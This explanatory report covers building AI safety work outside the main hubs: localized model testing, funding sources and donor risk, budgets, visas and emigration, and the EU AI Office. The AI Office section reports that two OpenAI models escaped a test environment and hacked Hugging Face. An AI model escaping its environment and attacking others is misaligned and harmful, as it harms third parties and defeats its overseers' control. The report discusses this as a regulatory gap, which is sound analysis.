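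Taking part doesn't necessarily bring much influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's role in the first exercise as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models or define the measures. That seems fair, although Kenya did write ten fraud tasks for the second exercise. An organization invited to such an exercise should ask to help design the test. More invitations may follow, since thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised in New Delhi to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages.

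### Translate, adapt or write anew

Translation is the cheapest option, and it is good enough for material that doesn't depend on local context, such as an explanation of how language models work. One study in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating messages into English and checking them there caught abuse better than software built for multiple languages. But a team in Singapore found that training a content filter on crudely translated data made the filter worse.

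Material about law or daily life usually needs adapting. The joint test included a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which made no sense to the Canadian reviewers because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Akinode and colleagues turned a general prompt about cheating in exams into one about Uganda's national school exams. Models refused such adapted prompts least often, so testing with prompts that are only translated will probably make models look safer than they are.

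Writing new material takes the most work, but the amount can be manageable. The same team had people in Nigeria write 343 prompts about local institutions and conflicts, and native speakers then adapted the prompts for the other languages. A small group could translate its first course, then replace the foreign examples that participants say don't work. It can then write new material only for ministry briefings and for tests of harms that people abroad wouldn't think of.

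## Paying for an organization outside the hubs

A group outside the hubs can usually find a few thousand dollars for courses and events, but money for salaries is much harder to get. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), run by 16 volunteers, lists four grants in its appeal *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*: $27,000 from the platform grantmaking.ai, $15,000 from BlueDot, $12,500 from Coefficient Giving and $6,000 from Kairos, which supports student groups. Its funding contracts had ruled out salaries, so the directors paid a part-time operations lead from their own donations. The hub had asked for exactly $27,000 to employ one and a half senior people for six months, so the grantmaking.ai grant may be the first it can spend on staff.

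### The main sources of money

Coefficient Giving is unusual among large donors in taking applications, with an open call for training programs, events and shared offices. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly find their own grantees, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it gets. A founder in Warsaw therefore has to become known to these three before asking them for money.

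Large donors make medium-sized grants in Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant for a fellowship that helps people start careers in European AI policy. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the largest grant to a continental European group is $301,600 for Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that coordinates about 130 organizations.

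Smaller programs are a better place to start. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200, and applying for one of its Rapid Grants takes around 15 minutes. Smaller programs can still be competitive. In its first round, grantmaking.ai funded only 33 of 581 applicants. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools several donors' money, imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so one proposal can reach many funders.

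Few countries have a substantial national donor. Germany gained one in September 2026, when the technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, as reported in *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). His foundation's GTR AI Safety Fund accepts short proposals from any country. It has already supported Safe AI Germany, though it hasn't published the amount. National donation platforms such as Germany's Effektiv Spenden let residents make tax-deductible donations to recommended charities, but it is unclear how much they raise for local AI safety groups.

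Other European foundations focus more on rights than on catastrophes. In the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, the partners' main concerns are social justice, democracy and human rights. The fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* includes €179,400 for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group developing tests for chatbots used by government bodies. A safety group that tests models could plausibly apply for such money, but one that works on loss of control probably couldn't. Renewal is also uncertain, since the fund dropped 10 of the 24 grantees that reapplied.

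State research grants are larger and suit universities best. The British government's Alignment Project gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Applications came from 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*), so applicants in more than 30 countries got nothing. Latin American science councils fund AI research but seem to have no program for safety, so safety researchers there have to compete for general AI grants.

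EU grants are slow. In April 2026 the European Commission opened seven calls under its Digital Europe program, worth €63.2 million, on subjects such as health care and online safety, with deadlines around October (details in Superintelligence's *Four signals*). After the deadline, EU rules allow six months to inform applicants and three more to sign the contracts. Many Digital Europe grants cover only half of a project's costs. ML4Good's Commission funding shows that a field-building group can get EU money, but relying on a new application to pay next year's salaries would be risky.

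Public tenders pay for a fixed piece of work, often after delivery, so the contractor needs money in the meantime. The EU AI Office buys model evaluations through tenders, but philanthropy also pays for some of the work the Office needs. For example, Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force that tests models for manipulation on the Office's behalf.

Fees are steadier, but they require enough local customers. *Mox is the largest AI safety community space in San Francisco* describes a shared workspace with 183 members. The workspace took in about $100,000 a month from memberships, offices and visiting programs, spent about $130,000, and had only a few months' reserves in early 2026. Its managers expected to break even by the end of the year. A workspace in Sofia would pay less rent but would have far fewer AI safety organizations to charge.

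| Source | Typical size | Time to decision | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $12,000 to $160 million | Up to 3 months for field-building applications | Bears on catastrophic risk |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | AI safety or biosecurity |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks | New project or organization |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Sometimes days | Proposal is public |
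| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Early-stage work |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First reply in about 21 days | No restriction by country |
| European AI & Society Fund | About €130,000 in one renewal round | Unclear | Public-interest work on AI |
| British Alignment Project | £50,000–1 million | Unclear | Alignment research |
| Digital Europe | About €9 million per call | Up to 9 months after the deadline | Often half the costs from elsewhere |
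| Tenders and fees | Depends on the contract or customer | Varies | A buyer for the service |

### Charity law and exchange rates

A grant can fall through because of paperwork even when the donor wants to make it. An American private foundation that gives abroad generally has to establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US charity, or monitor how it spends the money. A new group can often avoid these requirements by finding a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the grant and passes it on for a fee.

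The recipient's own country may have rules too. German charity law lists the purposes a charity can serve, and AI safety isn't one of them, so groups usually register as serving education or research. In India, an organization needs government registration or permission before it can accept foreign donations. Some funders also restrict where applicants can be. Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training, has a $5 million safety fund open only to people based in the US or UK.

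Individual donors often lose their tax deduction when they give to a foreign charity. EU residents have a right to deduct gifts to charities in other member states, but they may have to show that the charity would qualify in their own country, which few people will do for a €50 gift.

Exchange rates are easy to overlook. Coefficient Giving set its January 2025 grant to ARENA in pounds, at £845,790 (Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*), which protects a British program if the dollar falls. In Argentina, dollars are probably safer, because inflation can quickly erode a grant in pesos. But prices there sometimes rise faster than the peso falls, which raises costs in dollars too, so the budget needs a margin.

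### Which regions get the money

Nobody seems to have added up AI safety funding by region. The most useful figure for Latin America is a rough estimate that Coefficient Giving has spent about $800,000 on field-building there, over a handful of grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments for technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million in 2025 alone. That averages almost $1 million a day, which is more than the estimated total for Latin America. Even if the true total is twice the estimate, the region's share is tiny.

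The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but much of the growth is in very large grants. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Few groups outside the hubs could sensibly spend even 1% of that amount ($1.6 million) in a year.

Some of the new money also reached Europe and Asia through Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organization. Astralis concentrates on these two regions, including China. In 2026 it had mobilized more than $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million by December. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Astralis doesn't publish the size of these grants, so it is unclear how much each region gets.

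Beckers's commitment adds between €7 million and €17 million a year, though his fund isn't reserved for Germans. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists no comparable new donor for Africa or Latin America. In Buenos Aires, the visible new funding was the $27,000 from grantmaking.ai.

### A budget for three people

Low costs are the main financial advantage of working outside the hubs. The budget below is for an organization with three full-time staff. In Buenos Aires, BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a senior role, or $36,000 a year. In the Bay Area, MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* offers $44 to $58 an hour, or about $106,000 a year at the midpoint, and Mox charges $800 a month for a desk. The budget uses $500 a month for a small office in Buenos Aires. That is the rent an applicant gave for a home there in Manifund's *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*,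 and an office could cost more.

| | Buenos Aires | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Three salaries, per year | $108,000 | $318,000 |
| Office, per year | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Total, per year | $114,000 | $347,000 |
| Total, per month | $9,500 | $28,900 |

Payroll taxes, insurance, travel and computing would add to these costs. The Bay Area figure may also be low for experienced staff. Jobera's *Social Community Manager* (2026) lists a job at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco at $120,000 to $160,000. Three salaries at the midpoint of that range would bring the total to about $449,000.

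Suppose that one donor provides 80% of the Buenos Aires budget and leaves when the organization has $57,000 in the bank, enough for six months of spending. The other donors still give $1,900 a month, so savings have to cover the remaining $7,600 and last seven and a half months. If local prices rose by 30% in dollar terms, the savings would last about five and a half months.

With the same savings and other income, the Bay Area team would run out of money in about two months. Coefficient Giving can take three months to decide on an application, so the Bay Area team might close before it got an answer, while the Buenos Aires team would have time to apply, be refused and apply again. In practice, a Bay Area organization would probably have more savings and know more donors, but it would also need to raise three times as much money.

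### When the main donor leaves

The worst funding shock so far was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its Future Fund, launched that February, had quickly become one of the largest donors to AI safety and effective altruism. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Effective altruism groups across Latin America had to cancel outreach. FTX's bankruptcy estate also tried to recover money that grantees had already received.

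Grantees could have acted on two warning signs without suspecting fraud. The donor's wealth depended on one young company in a volatile industry, and some grantees were planning around money that had been promised but not paid. The first is becoming relevant again, because much of the new philanthropy that funders expect would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving is preparing for that money but admits that nobody knows how much will come or when.

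Donors can also withdraw gradually. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA Funds program that supported many individuals and small projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. The number of grants fell from at least 100 a year to 20. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Anyone who relied on the fund could have seen the decline in its public grants database well before it closed.

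An organization with several donors may still get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a Californian research organization, but Longterm Wiki (2026) records a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving that year, which must be most of the total.

A director can also easily count the same donor twice. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which funds BlueDot. In 2026 he also provided nearly half the money in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, and contributed to Lightcone Commons. A group with grants from all four could still lose most of its income if he stopped giving. A director should trace each grant back to the person whose money it is, then work out how long the organization could last without that person.

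It helps to decide in advance what to cut. When AI Safety Camp was raising money for its eleventh edition, its two organizers published what they would do at each level of funding. At the lowest, they would live on $18,000 each and support 10 projects, then return to full editions once they had more money. Many small organizations lack such a plan and have to improvise when a grant falls through.

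### When nearly all the money is foreign

An organization with secure funding can still lose the trust of people in its own country. Latin American universities and ministries, for example, are understandably wary of a group that depends on American donors and may be promoting someone else's agenda. Their distrust makes it harder to create the permanent institutions that could eventually provide local money.

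Diversifying among foreign donors does little to solve this problem. A foreign government can be a worse funder than a foreign foundation. The U.S. Mission to Argentina (2026) offers grants for training in responsible AI based on American technological standards. A group that accepted one might do useful work, but it would struggle to appear neutral when Argentine officials discuss which country's technology to buy.

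The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't want to recommend grants for work that would inflame public discussion of AI. That is reasonable for a donor, but people in California may misjudge what would be inflammatory in São Paulo.

An early sign of trouble is that officials ask who pays for an organization before they ask what it does. Another is that local partners will attend events but don't want their names on a report. It is also a bad sign if the organization changes its priorities whenever its main donor does, or if everyone who can dismiss its director lives abroad.

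The organization can publish its donors and their conditions, and put respected local people on its board. Astralis has gone further than most foundations by drawing on more than a dozen donors and refusing money from governments, major AI companies and their employees. That should reassure a ministry worried about corporate influence, though it won't make the money local. Even a small domestic contribution, such as free rooms from a university, shows that someone in the country values the work. No good evidence shows how large the local share has to be before officials stop worrying.

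### Why funders hold back

One reason for funders to prefer organizations they know is that there are few proven leaders outside the hubs. BAISH thinks the most likely reason its project would fail is that it couldn't find the right people for its senior jobs, for which it had only one strong candidate. More money wouldn't have solved that immediately. Funding the wrong group can also do lasting damage in a small country, where the first AI safety group an official meets may shape their view of the whole subject.

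Vetting also takes a lot of staff time. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. If 50 of them allocate $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $20 million, or $10,000 for every working hour. At that rate, an investigator could spend less than three hours on a $27,000 grant. Checking references, budgets and legal status in an unfamiliar country can easily take longer, while a large grant to a known team in Berkeley may take little more work. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its impact and expects to keep refusing good proposals.

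Oversight is also harder from a distance. A grantmaker in San Francisco hears informally when a local organization is in trouble. With a grantee in Nairobi or Bogotá, the same grantmaker may have to rely on written reports and an occasional call, often in the grantee's second language, and may not know whether the grantee's meeting with a deputy minister was a breakthrough or just a courtesy.

Critics reply that funders often check whether they know an applicant's references when they should be judging the work. This seems partly right. A funder can directly assess a course, a policy draft or a safety test in Hausa, with help from a reader who knows the language. But good past work doesn't prove that someone can manage three employees and a bank account, so funders still need a way to check that.

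The best answer is probably to give people in the region a budget and let them make small grants. Manifund already does something similar with its regrantors, who can fund projects on their own judgment. A regrantor in Buenos Aires could give a new group its first $10,000, visit it a few times and recommend it to a larger donor a year later. The donor would still have to choose and supervise the regrantor, but would only have to vet one person instead of twenty.

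## Keeping people: emigration, visas and remote work

A researcher from Nairobi or Bucharest who has just finished a fellowship can move to a hub, work remotely for an organization there, or build something at home. Moving gives access to the most jobs and supervisors. Remote work lets people keep their home and stay near their family, if they can find an employer that allows it. Building something at home may do the most for the local community, but it usually pays badly and often means working without anyone more experienced nearby.

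The difference in pay is large even for trainees. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows get $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the 12-week program, plus housing and travel. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub budgets less than that for six months of a senior person's work.

Age also affects who leaves. A 23-year-old can often move to Berkeley at short notice, while a 40-year-old engineer with children in school usually can't, and the field is short of experienced people. For policy work, moving can be a poor choice. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* (2026), a Latin American forum user asked whether people like them have to migrate to the US, where many influential jobs require citizenship. Someone who can't get those jobs may have more influence working with their own government.

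### Where fellowship alumni go

Nobody seems to have published data on where AI safety fellows live after their fellowships, or on how many from outside the hubs go home. The best dataset, from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers employment instead. It includes 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. About 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, though Clay judged this quickly and by eye. The true share may be lower, because people who have left the field are probably less likely to list the fellowship.

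ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, lists 27 former fellows in *Alumni outcomes*, nearly all of them at American or British organizations. ERA picked these people as successes, so the list is weak evidence about the other alumni. Some of those listed may also work remotely.

There are better data on AI researchers in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks people outside China who publish AI research or release models. The number moving to the US fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. The US still had a net gain of about 26 people a month in 2025, down from a peak of 325 in 2022. Britain gained about five a month, while India lost 17, Canada seven and Brazil four.

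These numbers are so small that the database probably misses many moves, especially by young people who have published little. India's loss, for example, is about 200 people a year out of 50,460. The database also leaves out most of Africa. The fall in migration to the US looks too large to be an accident of the data, but AI safety may not follow the trend, because so many of its jobs are in the Bay Area.

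### The main visa routes

The British and EU amounts in this table are from 2025, so applicants should check them.

| Route | Main requirement | Time and cost | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US J-1 | Place on an approved exchange program | Five weeks to several months; about $400 | Proving an intention to go home |
| US H-1B | Job offer and a degree | Lottery in March, start in October; $100,000 fee suspended | The lottery |
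| US O-1 | Sponsor and a record of distinction | About three weeks with a fast-track fee of nearly $3,000, plus lawyers | Too few achievements |
| UK academic visit | Invitation, for up to six months | About three weeks and £130 if a visa is needed | Proving funds and a return home |
| UK Global Talent | Endorsement by an approved body | Up to about three months; nearly £6,000 for five years | The endorsement |
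| EU Blue Card | Job contract above a salary threshold | Up to 90 days after a complete application; usually under €500 | Low nonprofit salaries |
| EU researcher permit | Agreement with a research organization | Up to 90 days; usually under €500 | Host may need official approval |

Most foreigners who join MATS in Berkeley need a J-1 visa and have little time to get it. MATS planned to send offers for its winter 2027 program in early to mid-November and start on January 19. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, allows a month for its own J-1 paperwork, then a week to several months for the visa. If MATS's paperwork takes as long, a fellow has five or six weeks to get the visa from a consulate.

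The applicant also has to convince the consulate that they will go home. SLMath (2023), a mathematics institute in Berkeley, warned its visitors that any remark suggesting they might stay would probably lead to a refusal. Some J-1 holders, including many with government funding, must then spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence. This requirement is inconvenient for the researcher, but it may bring useful people back to cities such as Sofia or Lagos.

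The H-1B is the standard US visa for skilled employees. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Employers enter a lottery each March for jobs that start in October. A MATS fellow who finishes in April without a sponsor has just missed the lottery and may wait 18 months to start a job on an H-1B.

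In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, traces its history:

- In October 2025 the immigration agency limited the fee to people outside the US, so students and fellows already there could switch to an H-1B without paying.
- A court in Washington upheld the fee in December, but one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court left that second ruling in force in July.
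- Trump extended the fee for another year in September 2026. Another court then blocked it on procedural grounds, and by late November the government had suspended it while the cases continued.

The government has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B under the annual limit. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the limit, so they would avoid both this fee and the lottery. A safety nonprofit that qualifies as a research organization could then have a rare advantage over an AI company in hiring foreigners.

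The O-1 visa has no annual limit or lottery. It is for people of "extraordinary ability", which applicants can show with influential papers, peer reviewing or press coverage. A new fellow with one workshop paper would struggle, but a researcher with several years of good publications has a fair chance.

A PhD is a slower way into the US and may become harder. *US Ends Duration of Status for Student and Journalist Visas* (2026) reports a new rule that caps student and J-1 stays at four years unless the government grants an extension. Many American PhDs take longer than four years.

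Britain is simpler to enter for a short fellowship. Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) tells fellows that they can come to London for up to six months as academic visitors, and that many nationalities need no visa. MATS suggests its London office to people who can't get into the US, but it offers no visa support there, so this option helps a German fellow much more than a Pakistani one, who needs a visa. Visitors also can't take a job when the fellowship ends, whereas a Global Talent visa lets its holder change employers or found an organization.

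The EU Blue Card suits people with a well-paid job. Germany's salary threshold was about €48,000 a year in 2025, more than some small nonprofits pay. The researcher permit has no EU-wide salary threshold and lets people stay for at least nine months after their research ends to look for work or start a business. A new nonprofit that isn't an approved host could ask a university to host the researcher.

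### Refused visits

Many people can't get a visa to visit a hub, even for a conference. In 2024 the Schengen countries refused about half of the short-stay visa applications from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nigeria, and about 15% of those from India. Devex's *How visa laws hamper development work and what to do about it* cites research showing that the United States refused study visas to 54% of African applicants in 2022, compared with 9% of Europeans. It also reports that 33% of African academics and 40% of Asian academics had visa problems, compared with 9% of those from Europe and North America.

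Fortune (2019) reported that the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, had warned about the effect of visa rules on AI research. The group argued that safe systems need contributions from the people whom those rules keep out.

Visa problems can keep African researchers from attending events even within Africa. THISDAY's *Visa Rejections Stalling Health Research in Nigeria, Other African Countries* (2025) describes Nigerian scientists who missed a conference in Johannesburg. Organizers should send invitation letters months ahead, choose a country that most participants can enter, and let people who are refused visas take part online.

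### What remote work can replace

Working at a distance seems to hurt a team most when it is still looking for ideas. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half century and found that teams spread across cities produced less disruptive work. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work cited it without citing its predecessors. Remote members did more of the technical work and less of the thinking about what to study. But an earlier working paper co-written by Frey found that the disadvantage had disappeared by the 2010s. The question remains open, and neither study was about AI safety.

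Fellows also value the professional connections they make in a hub. Of the 123 MATS alumni who chose to answer a 2025 survey, 24 credited the program with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A remote fellow can get a reference from weekly calls with a mentor, but is less likely to meet a future employer informally.

Time zones are manageable for most of Europe, Africa and Latin America. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* puts the start of serious scheduling problems at about UTC+6 (Bangladesh). Scheduling is harder from Tokyo than from Sydney, where the working morning overlaps with the afternoon in San Francisco.

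Anyone with a good connection and some money can rent computing power and use most released models, except in a few excluded countries. In parts of Africa, the connection is a problem. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* reports an average of 87 blackouts a year in African countries, compared with about one in North America. A local office with backup power may therefore help a remote researcher more than a larger computing grant would.

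Some work can only be done in the hubs. AI companies keep unreleased models on their own systems and limit who can use them, and government institutes often require a security clearance that takes years of residence to get. Anthropic's fellowship can be done remotely, but only by people who live in the US, UK or Canada and have the right to work there. Someone in Nairobi can more easily study open-weight models, build tests or work on policy than do this restricted work.

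Remote jobs can also take people away from the local field. In the 2024 video report *Latin America's AI specialists head to richer pastures*, the Argentine researcher Beatriz Busaniche complained that rich countries extract the region's graduates through remote work as well as emigration. Unlike emigrants, though, remote workers in Buenos Aires can still teach an evening course there.

### Does emigration drain local groups?

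For years, organizers outside the hubs have complained about losing their best people. According to *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, Seattle's rationality community, which overlapped with AI safety, lost at least six members, including organizers, in less than two years. Its regular reading groups stopped for over a year. It recovered after essentially merging with the local effective altruists, who had brought in new people.

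*Changes in Community Dynamics* predicted that hiring away too many local organizers at once could cut off hub organizations' supply of new hires, because local groups find and train the people they hire. That hasn't happened to the field as a whole, which has kept growing quickly, but this growth does little to help a small country that has lost its only organizer. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* concludes that the region's training programs still mostly feed "people outward", because it has no permanent institutions to keep them.

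Others argue that people should work where they can do the most good. A researcher with no supervisor or salary in Brisbane may do far more in London. An organizer in Edinburgh pointed out that groups can easily undervalue what emigrants achieve, because they hear every month from members who stay but almost never from those who leave. Some emigrants also come back with experience and contacts. Jan Kulveit, for example, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before starting the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague.

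Research on the brain drain has found both gains and losses for the countries people leave. Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008) found that the chance to emigrate encourages people to get an education, and that a poor country can end up with more skilled people than it would otherwise have had. The countries that lost out tended to have more than about 20% of their skilled people abroad. Abarcar and Theoharides found that when the US admitted more foreign nurses, about nine new nurses qualified in the Philippines for each one who left.

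The Philippine result depended on nursing schools that could expand quickly. AI safety has few teachers outside the hubs. If a group with five trained people loses the only one able to supervise others, it can't train many replacements, even if the prospect of a job in London attracts students. There also seems to be no published evidence that emigrants send significant money back to their local AI safety groups.

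A camp in South Africa shows both effects on a small scale. According to a report on Manifund, a third of the 24 participants applied for entry-level positions such as Anthropic's fellowship. Six people founded the first AI safety groups at two South African universities. The camp took place in late 2024, so it is too early to know how many of the founders will stay.

Losing a junior researcher probably does little harm to a local group and may be good for the field, but the group's work can stop if an organizer or supervisor leaves. A group can reduce that risk by having two people share the main job and by planning a handover each year, as student groups do.

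### Getting people to stay or come back

*From Brain Drain to Brain Regain* (Velasco, Levels and colleagues, 2026) looks at how countries can benefit from their emigrants, including through education programs, mobility policies and partnerships with companies. AI safety groups have much less money than governments, but they can try several things.

**Return grants** pay researchers to work in their home country after a period abroad. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) found that China's Young Thousand Talents program attracted very good scientists, though not the very best, and that after returning they led more papers than similar scientists who stayed abroad. The main reasons were bigger teams and more funding, so a grant should ideally pay for an assistant too.

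The MATS extension could serve as a return grant. It provides 6 to 12 months of stipend, housing and computing, and fellows can do it remotely if their mentor agrees. MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for it. A return grant is failing if people leave again as soon as it ends, or if they come home but never meet anyone in the local group.

**A local office of a hub organization** can offer a steady salary and bring in senior staff. It does little for the local field if it handles only sales or events, or if anyone who wants a promotion has to move to headquarters.

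**A shared workspace** gives remote workers company and lets newcomers meet them. It is hard to start because few people will pay for desks before others have joined. Renting four desks in an existing office is a cheap way to test demand. If the desks are full only on event nights, the local community probably doesn't need its own lease yet.

Visiting periods let people spend a few weeks or months in a hub and bring home what they learn. If most visitors end up taking jobs in the hub, the funder should judge the program as a recruitment scheme.

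Organizations outside the main centers can also host visiting researchers. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month program that AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town in 2026. Its ten fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and Brazil, and their mentors were from institutions such as Google DeepMind and MIT. The local staff gained experience of running a research program, but the fellows may well continue their research elsewhere. Pivotal moved its fellowship from Switzerland to London, partly because a seasonal program had kept few people in Switzerland. A host city needs at least one or two permanent jobs for the best fellows when the program ends.

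## Supplying expertise to a regulator: Brussels and the EU AI Office

No leading AI company has its headquarters in Brussels, but the European Commission's AI Office is there, and it pays people to work on AI safety and has legal power over the companies. Most places outside the hubs have no such institution. The Office enforces the AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and technical staff, but no comparable law to enforce.

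The work is also close to what safety specialists already do. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* describes a safety unit that tries to prevent large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The office's influence may reach beyond Europe. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, said leading developers had shown interest in using the EU's Code of Practice as a baseline worldwide.

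### What the law requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the Commission may revise. The provider of such a model must:

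- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Safety researchers have often struggled to get governments to discuss loss of control at all, so its inclusion in EU enforcement is a considerable success for them.

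The Act doesn't specify how thorough the tests have to be. The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but must show their compliance another way.

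These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Office's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, kept those dates but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Groups that work on discrimination or workers' rights therefore lost more from the delay than groups that work on frontier models. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

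### What the AI Office can demand

The Office can demand documents, require access to a model to run its own tests, and order the provider to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for a startup with a turnover of €100 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

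In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier made a point of mentioning these powers in September 2026, when a journalist asked about recent incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The powers are weakest before a model is released. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Act generally exempts testing done before release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the attack, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). This is a serious gap for people worried about loss of control, because a dangerous model can escape before it is released.

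### Getting a job at the Office

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety unit range from 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to just over 40. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament (MEP) and said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute and Simon Möller from Google.

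The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that about 40 contract posts will open in 2027, mainly in these two units, if the EU budget allows. Applications closed on September 8, 2026. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, described 38 extra people as already on their way, which seems premature because the posts still depended on the budget.

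Most of these hires will be contract agents, who start on a one-year contract and can stay for up to six years. They need EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a working knowledge of another, and they must pass a standard computer-based test. The Commission considers only people who have both applied for the particular vacancy and registered in its general recruitment database. Registration is always open, so a training program could have its European graduates register well before the next call.

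The technical posts cover model testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and forecasting. The Office also wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff who can keep track of deadlines and correspondence with companies. A legal officer with a master's degree needs two years' experience in areas such as EU digital or competition law. These jobs suit experienced people who lack the technical skills for a fellowship.

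Senior posts sometimes go to temporary agents on a higher pay scale, such as the job in the European Commission's *Team Leader Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products* (2025). Salaries in the Office's 2025 advertisements ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay very little tax, according to Transformer. These salaries are high compared with those at most nonprofits in Sofia or Warsaw, but a leading AI company may pay a technical specialist ten times as much.

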